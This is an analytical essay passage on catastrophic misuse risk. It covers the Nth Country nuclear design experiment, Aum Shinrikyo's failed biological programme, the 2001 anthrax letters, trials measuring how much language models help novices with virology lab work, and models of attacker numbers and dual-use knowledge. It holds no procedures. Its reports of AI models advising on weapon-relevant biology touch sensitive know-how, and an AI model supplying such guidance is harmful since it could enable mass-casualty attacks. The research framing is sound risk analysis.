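In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret test of whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon from published sources. The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, the physicists could use only open literature and unclassified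 computing and technical support. They and the committee overseeing them communicated in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer by reacting to a question or idea.

The Nth Country Experiment, as Livermore called the project, took three years instead of the planned one. By the end of 1966 Dobson and Selden had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for a truck or an aeroplane. Nobody built it, and its "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, later told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

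The experimenters had two advantages over the physicists of the Manhattan Project: they knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of research published since the war. But when someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested that they could not, because Livermore had picked people from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experimenters chose the harder of two types of weapon, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a government might care more about quick results and that a terrorist surely would.

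Dobson and Selden also had no plutonium. According to an appendix to their report, producing it would be the major expense of the weapon. The plants would cost about $60m in the prices of the time and around $10m a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. No private person could have paid for that in secret. Dobson and Selden only produced a design on paper, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have built a bomb themselves. Frank thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to transfer than documents.

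Theodore Taylor feared that somebody would steal the material for a bomb instead of producing it. He had designed bombs at Los Alamos, including the lightest fission weapon of its time, and he believed that other people could do the same with far fewer resources. John McPhee set out Taylor's case in *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974). He reported that some physicists with weapons experience believed one person could make a bomb alone, using material stolen from private industry, though most people in the nuclear business thought that almost nobody could do it without repeating the Manhattan Project. Taylor was especially worried because nuclear power was growing, and he expected that there would soon be hundreds of times as much weapons-grade material.

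One professional whom McPhee quoted expected a nuclear explosion to "kill a lot of people" every four or five years. At that rate there would have been at least ten by now, but there have been none. Taylor's warning may have helped prevent them. In a 1974 *Physics Today* review of McPhee's book and a study of nuclear theft that Taylor had co-written, Higinbotham credited both works with stirring up interest in safeguards. By then the security of nuclear material had replaced reactor safety as the industry's main public controversy.

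Nobody can say how much the lack of nuclear terrorist attacks since then is due to better guarding and how much to difficulties that Taylor, an exceptionally gifted designer, may have underrated. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Selden still thought that terrorists could build a nuclear weapon if they were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". Very few people meet either condition, and a group that met both would still need the fissile material.

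Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a weapon kept out of private hands mainly by one barrier, the difficulty of getting fissile material. Knowledge of the design has spread for sixty years, yet nobody has built a private bomb. Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" are so alarming because they would need no fissile material, which would remove the only barrier that has held.

### A cult with money and scientists

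Biological materials are much harder to guard than plutonium, because living things reproduce. One rich and determined group spent several years trying to carry out a devastating biological attack, and it should have been able to do so if materials were the only serious obstacle.

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would help to avert, later decided that only they would survive it, and eventually decided that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. Few organisations have fitted Bostrom's description of the apocalyptic residual so well.

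Much of what outsiders know about the cult's biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team, which interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the team's research, describes the cult's biological programme as the most extensive yet discovered outside a state. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

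In 1990 and 1993 the cult tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, mostly in and around Tokyo. Yuki and colleagues estimate that it produced about 450 tonnes of what it believed to be the toxin. No one is known to have fallen ill. Several members, including one who fell into a tank and nearly drowned, accidentally exposed themselves without suffering any effects. Bleek thinks that the cult most likely never had a dangerous form of either agent, and that if it had, it would probably have failed at one of several later stages.

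The cult was more successful with chemicals. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult achieved nothing deadlier despite having thousands of members and years of preparation, and several lone gunmen have each killed more people.

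Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes mainly to hands-on skill. Someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe, he said, but for biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The cult's chief biologist had trained on viruses and lacked that feel. The cult could have paid someone who had it, but hiring an outsider for such a project would have been dangerous.

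The need for secrecy hurt the cult in other ways. It avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace a purchase to it after an attack. When the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal in 1990, the others expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. The cult also judged its own work poorly. A small circle of leaders ran the programmes themselves, even driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

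The need for secrecy hindered the cult even though the police investigated it poorly. In 1993, after neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. A competent investigation might have ended the programme two years earlier. Secrecy can therefore seriously hinder a group even when the authorities are hardly looking, because fear of discovery leads it to make bad decisions.

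Aum's failure is evidence against the premise that such weapons are already easy to make, but it does not show how long they will stay difficult to make. Bleek believes that the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty, and another group could be more competent. The sample is also tiny, since he knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which groups with bizarre beliefs keep firing empty chambers until one is loaded. Fox News reported his view that smaller chemical equipment and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, had increased the risk since the 1990s.

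### The anthrax letters

The other effort on Bleek's list was much smaller. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media organisations and members of Congress. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal.

In February 2010 the Justice Department announced that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. He had killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing their case, so no court heard the evidence. Investigators had conducted more than 10,000 interviews on six continents. The official summary, as the Harvard National Security Journal (2010) quotes it, said that by 2007 they had "conclusively determined" which batch of spores was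 the source for the attacks, and that Ivins had created and looked after that batch.

A National Research Council committee that independently reviewed the science at the FBI's request thought this was too strong. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the spores in the letters were genetically similar in several ways to those in Ivins's flask, which was consistent with their having come from it. But the committee found that the FBI had not definitively explored other explanations, such as the same genetic changes arising independently, and that the data did not rule out other sources. Alice Gast, who chaired the committee, told reporters that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011).

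The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. It did not review the classified material or the ordinary detective work, and in a reply that the Justice Department published, the FBI said that its case had always rested on the whole investigation. The two bodies therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested. The laboratory evidence does not rule out another culprit, and the committee did not judge whether the rest of the evidence does.

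If the FBI is right, Ivins faced few of the barriers that defeated Aum. His job had given him the skill, material and equipment, as well as a legitimate reason to use them, and he had no accomplices who could betray him. He succeeded in infecting people and the much wealthier cult did not, which suggests that a job in a laboratory matters more than money for biological attacks. Controls that keep strangers away from dangerous materials offer little protection against someone whose work requires them.

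If the FBI is wrong, the letters are weaker evidence about insiders, though they still suggest that the attacker was skilled. The Council's committee found that even if the spores descended from those in Ivins's flask, somebody must have done further laboratory work before posting them.

The five deaths are also a poor measure of how many people the attacker could have killed, because nobody knows whether whoever sent the letters wanted to kill as many as possible. The case shows that one skilled person could carry out a fatal biological attack in 2001, but it isn't evidence that such a person could have killed a million people. How many people with that skill would want to is a separate question, since those who have the ability may lack the motive.

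### Novices with language models

Aum's chief biologist could not have learned a feel for working with bacteria from a book. Large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, might come closer than a book to replacing a teacher, because a user can describe what went wrong, send a photograph and ask what to try next. Researchers call this benefit uplift, meaning how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help.

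*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of uplift so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked by themselves in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training and four hours' instruction in using language models, but no lessons in biology. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

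Four people with language models, or 5.2 per cent, completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence, compared with five people with only the internet, or 6.6 per cent. This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Its members also tended to get further through the procedures.

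After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model for a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore be lowering a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubling them. A tenfold increase is very unlikely, at least for models of that generation.

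The main comparison was likely to detect only a very large effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group to finish the core sequence. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference.

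In the internet group, which had no language models, 55 per cent of the novices grew human cells. This was supposed to be difficult without a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hands-on skill was still a high barrier for the novices, but nine of the 153 across both groups completed the core sequence within eight weeks without a teacher.

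The participants also had help that an attacker would lack. The organisers gave them a stocked laboratory and paid them by the hour, and nobody had to work in secret. The participants did each task separately and didn't have to combine them into one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that any participant could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone.

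### The dispute over hands-on skill

The language models may have helped so little because text cannot convey the manual and visual skills required, in which case better models will not change much. Or the models of 2025 may simply have given bad advice, in which case the barrier will fall as the advice improves.

Many people who work in laboratories believe that text conveys practical skill poorly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is based on the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Many of the scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) doubted that AI could match their practical judgement, which relies on sight, touch and even smell. One said that AI could help with pieces of an experiment but could not plan all of it, because that takes first-hand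 knowledge of a particular laboratory's layout. These experts were judging the value of their own expertise, so their opinions deserve some caution. But Hong's participants had a similar experience, with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what to do with one's hands.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing that held the novices back. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models frequently made mistakes a beginner could not spot in a task that involved analysing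 DNA sequences.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an analysis that makes a more radical argument, that people have exaggerated the barrier of tacit knowledge all along. The analysis found that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live disease-causing virus from synthetic DNA. If so, bad advice is ceasing to be an obstacle. But beginners may still fail to carry out correct instructions, and finding out how often they succeed would take another laboratory trial with current models. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves accept that written help has limits.

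The benefit is already large on tasks that need only a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert results. The 4.16 figure is not directly comparable with Hong's 1.4, because accuracy on a set of questions and success at a laboratory bench are different measures. The contrast still suggests that AI has so far lowered the knowledge barrier much more than the skill barrier.

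AI companies also test models for practical know-how, which is hard to do in writing. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used unpublished multiple-choice questions developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some have answers known only to people who have tried a procedure themselves. All the models scored above 63 per cent, the 80th percentile for PhD-level experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. This is evidence that people can put at least some tacit knowledge into words and that models have absorbed some of it. The test does not measure whether someone who reads the right answer can then do the work.

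Practical skill also includes deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The researchers based these criteria on the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally good choice. They also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice would not know that the agent needed one.

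People with some training may therefore gain more from language models than novices do. Hong and colleagues note that an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which a beginner often cannot do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that experts may use AI to bridge gaps between their own field and a neighbouring one. Aum's chief biologist had such a gap, as a virologist working with bacteria, and he could not consult a specialist without risking exposure. A language model might have advised him without adding another person to the conspiracy, although the company running it could have noticed his questions.

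A trial of novices is not designed to measure this kind of uplift. Scientists in neighbouring fields are far fewer than novices, but many already have a laboratory and some of the skill. If all they lack is advice from a machine, the number of capable people could grow considerably while the success rate of beginners stays near 5 per cent. For most of these scientists, the hardest remaining barrier would then be access to the materials.

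## How many people must have access before someone uses it

The argument's fourth premise is that if some people are able to kill on a catastrophic scale, at least one of them will. Most people would never consider it, but a large enough group may include someone who would do it, even if the chance for each person is tiny.

### The basic arithmetic

Suppose N people have access to a weapon, and each has a chance p of using it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody uses it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one use is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the chance of an attack in a given year is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand people, 1 per cent with ten thousand and 63 per cent with a million. With a million people, the average is one attack a year, but some years would have several and others none.

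The risk also accumulates over time. If ten thousand people kept their access for fifty years, the chance of at least one attack would be 39 per cent, although an attack would be very unlikely in any single year. The formula gives the chance of an attempt, and attempts can fail, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks did. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each person's chance of carrying out a successful attack is a tenth of p.

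People differ in how likely they are to attack. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the chance of an attack is 63 per cent. If one of them is certain to attack and the rest never would, the average p is still one in a million, but the chance of an attack is 100 per cent.

Not knowing the average has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody would ever use the weapon and a 10 per cent chance that p is one in 100,000 for everyone. The best single guess for p is still one in a million, but the chance that a million people produce an attack this year is only about 10 per cent. Putting a best guess into the formula can therefore overstate the risk considerably, because the formula leaves out the possibility that hardly anyone is willing to use the weapon.

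People also influence one another's decisions to attack. Amodei observes that styles of mass murder come and go like fads. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, though no change in technology explains the shift. Bostrom expects that after one person had destroyed a city, the idea would occur to people everywhere. The first attack might therefore make other people more likely to attack, so that long quiet periods would alternate with clusters of attacks.

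### How long a civilisation would last

The physician John Sotos used the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a civilisation can survive once many people are able to end it. He assumed that the first use ends the civilisation and that N and p stay constant. The median survival time is then about 0.7 ÷ (N × p) years. If a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance of acting in a year, the civilisation has an even chance of lasting 700 years.

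To roughly estimate N in a future where somebody has discovered how to end civilisation with genetic techniques, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million author names, of which some 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If those 180,000 people all gained the ability and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in a year, the median survival time would be about 39 years. At one in a hundred million, it would be about 390 years.

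Few of these authors could do anything of the kind today, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. He defines N as the number of people who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. For nuclear weapons, he puts N at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. The PubMed figure is better understood as the number of people with relevant experience who might gain the ability if a discovery made it much easier. Sotos thinks a few innovations could quickly raise N to 10,000. If p were one in ten million, the risk would then reach 1 per cent after about ten years.

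Sotos is especially concerned about a future in which hospitals treat cancer with viruses that staff design for each patient. If hospitals were as common everywhere as in the European Union, perhaps a million people would do this work. To keep the risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent over ten years, p would have to be less than one in a billion, which he suspects is impossible "given human nature".

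In Sotos's model, civilisation is certain to end eventually, however small p is, because the risk is constant and keeps accumulating. This result depends on the assumption that defences never catch up for good. Sotos defends the assumption by imagining a million possible attacks that each take a year to counter, which could keep a civilisation vulnerable for a million years. But he has no evidence that so many attacks exist, and a few defences that each worked against many kinds of attack would greatly shorten that period.

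Survival time also depends heavily on whether one attack is enough to end a civilization. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. That implies a thousand attacks in the first year. Yet the population lasts 8,000 years on average before it falls below 4,000, which Cooper counts as extinction, presumably because a smaller population contains fewer attackers and the survivors multiply between attacks. Sotos's formula, which assumes one attack is enough, gives a median survival time of about six hours with the same numbers.

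### Skill and the wish to kill

All of these calculations treat ability and motive as unrelated, but Amodei argues that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone with the skill to cause an epidemic is probably disciplined, with a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill as many people as he can, but he usually lacks the skill and patience to do more than carry out a shooting.

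There have been exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Amodei thinks such people become notorious because they are so unusual. He fears that AI will give an expert's skill to people with the motive. In January 2026 he judged that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

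Suppose a million experts have access to a weapon and each has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of an attack is then about 1 per cent a year. Suppose a tool then extends access to a hundred million less carefully selected people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of using it. The expected number of attackers is now about a hundred a year, and at least one is practically certain. The expected number has risen ten thousandfold because a hundred times as many people have access and each is a hundred times as likely to attack.

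The figures for p are invented, and advice from a machine would not give a hundred million people access if they still needed materials they could not get. Also, not everyone who would like to commit mass murder would stick with a long project. Amodei raises this objection himself and considers it the best one to his argument. A process that takes months may require more patience than most disturbed people have. Biological attacks may also put them off because the attacker could be infected, the victims are hard to choose, and disease does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. If only one in a thousand of those who would otherwise act persisted to the end, there would be one attacker every ten years instead of a hundred a year.

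Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown plenty of patience. He adds that advances in biology may let attackers single out victims, which would attract people with other motives. But he "would bet against" attacks beginning as soon as they become widely possible. He worries about the accumulated risk across millions of people and several years.

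Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict the claim that ability and motive rarely go together. Amodei answers that if an attack is hard to carry out, those who succeed will be capable, even if most people who want to attack are not. He predicts that if ability no longer mattered, many less capable people would kill, as such people already do in school shootings. His answer is sound for difficult attacks such as September 11, but less convincing for ordinary terrorism, much of which takes little education.

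The correlation can also run the other way, because people may acquire a skill in order to use it. Sotos mentions an extreme case of this, in which p equals one and the civilisation ends immediately. Few people will study for a decade just to carry out an attack. But if learning the skill took a few months with an AI tutor, those who made the effort might include most of the people who intended to attack. A forecaster would then do better to estimate how many people want to kill on this scale and what share of them could manage it than to count everyone with access and guess an average p.

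### Who has wanted mass death

Very few groups are known to have wanted to wipe out all or most of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) give three examples in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They write that Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction. R.I.S.E., an American group of the early 1970s, wanted to protect nature by killing most people with disease. The Gaia Liberation Front argued that the Earth could survive only if humans died out, and claimed that the technology to do this already existed.

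These groups differed greatly in how far they got. Aum and R.I.S.E. both took action. R.I.S.E. tried to contaminate Chicago's water supply in 1972, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025). Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the Gaia Liberation Front only for what it wrote. A published wish for extinction is weak evidence that someone would act on it, though it shows that the idea appeals to some people.

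The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* names three motives for destroying humanity. Some people believe that an apocalypse is desirable and that they have been chosen to start it, as Aum did. Others, such as R.I.S.E., think nature would be better off without people. A third possible motive is the wish to end all suffering, which would follow from a strict form of negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. The article supports this third motive only by arguing that someone could hold such a belief.

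People who want to kill indiscriminately need not have any doctrine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) includes school shooters among the people who could become a major hazard, because some of them want to kill as many people as possible before they die. They may greatly outnumber the people who want humanity to end. So far a shooter's weapons have limited how many people he can kill, and nobody knows how many shooters would have killed a million people rather than a dozen if they had been able to.

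Someone may also want mass death without wanting extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. It argues that many dangerous people have only one of these aims. Therefore, p has no single value. A weapon that could kill a million people in a chosen place would probably tempt more people than one that would kill everyone, including the attacker's own family and followers.

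The motives for smaller attacks are more ordinary. Bostrom compares his imaginary bomb-makers with malicious computer hackers, who have attacked for money, for political reasons and out of curiosity. Some have shut down a city's services for ransom. He grants that far fewer people would use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon, but thinks the same social and psychological factors may apply. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people today, belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would deter. He gives no data for the figure, and we can't confirm or refute it from the handful of groups known to have sought mass death.

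### Why there have been so few attacks

Thousands of biologists already have relevant training, and almost none have attacked anyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a 2015 risk assessment that recorded 24 crimes involving biological agents between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many of these incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. The crimes killed one person, and the only terrorist incident to kill anyone was the 2001 anthrax letters. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a later review, cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. The totals depend on what counts as an incident, but each comes to about one a year or fewer worldwide.

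The absence of a catastrophic attack is more reassuring if many people could have carried one out. Suppose that all 180,000 of Sotos's experienced authors had been capable of it for 25 years, a total of 4.5 million person-years. If each had a one in 1.5 million chance of attacking per year, there would have been a 95 per cent chance of at least one attack. Since there was none, p, the annual chance that a capable person attacks, was probably lower than that. But if just 1,000 people had been capable, the absence of attacks would only make it unlikely that p was above about one in 8,000, which would be alarming if many more people were capable.

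A sceptic therefore cannot rely fully on both of the usual reassurances. If hardly anyone has been capable of a catastrophic attack, the absence of one is little evidence of how capable people behave. The absence is good evidence that very few people want to kill on that scale if many have been capable of it, but then skill and materials have offered less protection than most experts believe. The difficulties of Aum and of the novices in Hong's laboratory trial suggest that few people have been capable.

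The record also covers mostly trained people, who have been selected for patience and have careers to protect. Even if their p is extremely low, it may be different for people who gain the ability without the training. If a hundred million people had access and p were one in 1.5 million, there would be about 67 attempts a year.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie give a different reply, based on the size of attacks. Past studies found that deaths from terrorism follow a power law, in which the chance of an attack falls by a constant factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. For chemical and biological terrorism that factor is only about three, so an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is about thirty times less likely than one that kills a single person. If there is one attack a year, the same calculation gives a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills more than a million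 people. Most of the expected deaths come from these rare extremes, which is why Rees, in his debate with Pinker, took little comfort from the lack of such attacks so far.

The one-in-a-thousand figure deserves little trust. It extrapolates from attacks that killed at most dozens of people to one far larger than any terrorist has carried out, and it assumes that the same pattern holds throughout. It also starts from one attack a year, although most recorded incidents killed nobody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their estimates as rough guesses that could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction. They add that figures based on past attacks leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons available to many more people.

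### Why halving the number of willing people helps so little

Type-1 vulnerabilities arise when mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals. Bostrom expects that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who want to kill, would reduce the risk from these vulnerabilities by only 5 to 10 per cent.

The number of willing people needed for devastation (the critical size of the residual) depends on how much harm each use of the weapon does. Nobody can know that for a weapon that hasn't been invented, so the critical size could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely.

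Suppose that 8,000 people are willing to attack, and that the critical number lies somewhere between 8 and 8,000, a range of three orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the critical number is between 4,000 and 8,000. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if each order of magnitude is equally likely to contain the critical number, the chance that halving helps is 0.3 divided by 3, or 10 per cent. The critical number cannot be less than one, so with 8,000 willing people the range can cover at most 3.9 orders of magnitude, in which case halving reduces the risk by about 8 per cent. A range of six orders of magnitude, which requires at least a million willing people, would lower the figure to 5 per cent.

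This is consistent with the basic formula, in which the effect of halving p depends on the expected number of attackers. If ten thousand people each have a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year, halving that chance cuts the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But if the expected number of attackers is a hundred a year, halving it leaves fifty, and an attack remains practically certain. Bostrom's figure applies once a vulnerability exists, when by definition enough people are already willing to act to make devastation extremely likely. If the expected number of attackers is still far below one, reducing it has a much larger benefit.

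The same reasoning applies to the number of people with access, because the expected number of attackers is that number (N) multiplied by the probability that each person would attack (p). Under Bostrom's assumptions, small reductions in either would rarely be decisive, but large ones could be. A tenfold reduction would lower the risk by 17 to 33 per cent. Bostrom thinks changing or checking people's motives is most useful soon after a discovery, when perhaps only the staff of one type of laboratory can use it. A few thousand employees might include only one or two people who would use it to attack, or none.

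### When good intentions are enough

So far p has stood for the chance that someone wants to do harm, which is tiny for most people. The chance that a well-meaning person makes a serious mistake is much larger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several people all want to serve the common good and each can act alone. In one of its hypothetical cases, a research team accidentally creates a dangerous virus. Most of the team want to keep it secret, but one member thinks publication would help people develop defences. He mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

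In their model, each person estimates the value of the step, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A single person then wrongly judges the step to be beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten, using the same formula as before with p at 16 per cent instead of one in a million. The most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the step is taken, and that estimate tends to be higher in larger groups.

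One remedy is for each person to act only if the benefits look large. If the action's true value is as likely to be good as bad and varies about as much as the errors, two people should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four people should each require at least 1. The group could also vote, or each member could predict how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues call the general rule the principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the bias.

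They acknowledge that history may not favour the principle, because dissidents acting alone have brought about much progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes this objection further, arguing that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back more than enough. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the author thinks that the dangers are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor".

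Bostrom and colleagues describe two historical cases that count against that last claim. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany would build one, so he confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

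Rotblat and the magazine's staff knew they were dealing with weapons, and each acted alone for what they considered the public good. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether either decision did more harm than good. Neither decision enabled private individuals or groups to build a nuclear weapon, because they still could not get fissile material. If a weapon needed only knowledge and common materials, a single well-meaning publication could make it available to everyone able to follow the instructions, including people who want to kill.

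## Knowledge that serves both help and harm

Rotblat's idea and the magazine's article were both about bombs, so the danger was obvious. But much of the knowledge that could help an attacker comes from people working on something else, such as medicine, energy or computing. Officials and scientists call such knowledge dual-use, though not always in the same sense.

### What "dual use" means

In export law, dual-use goods are civilian products that also have military uses. A guidance system for a space rocket could steer a missile, so a government may require a company to get a licence to export it. Governments worry that a foreign army will get better weapons.

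A broader meaning covers anything that can both help and harm people, whether or not it has a military use. Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher, has this meaning in mind when she describes AI as reshaping biotechnology "for good and for bad" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). The two meanings don't always cover the same things. A better field bandage has civilian and military uses but hardly any harmful ones, and a new poison might be useful to a murderer but not to an army. The drawback of the broader meaning is that it covers nearly everything, including kitchen knives, which is more than any government can review.

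American officials therefore work with a narrower category, dual use research of concern. In 2007 a federal advisory board defined it, roughly, as biological research that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" excludes most of science, including the discovery of DNA's structure. Many later weapons might depend on that discovery, but nobody could have misused it without much more research.

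Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk of harm from the spread of true information. A flask of virus in a vaccine laboratory is dual-use but not an information hazard, because it is an object that a guard can lock up. A true report that a bank is short of cash is an information hazard, because it can start a run that ruins the bank even if no depositor means any harm. Published instructions for misusing a germ would be both dual-use and an information hazard. Even without instructions, knowing that something is possible can help people do it, as it helped the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment.

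### Nielsen's argument about understanding

Nielsen thinks that deep knowledge cannot be divided into a helpful kind that a government could fund and a harmful kind that it could ban. To improve how a system behaves, people have to learn what controls it. That understanding is "value-free", because a fact about how a virus behaves, for example, has no purpose built into it. Once people can adjust something to make outcomes better, they can very often adjust it the other way to make them worse.

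Gene therapy, for example, can use modified viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Researchers must learn to control how these viruses interact with the immune system, how often they cause lethal side effects and how far they spread. Someone planning to do harm would want to control the same things. Nielsen concludes that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use".

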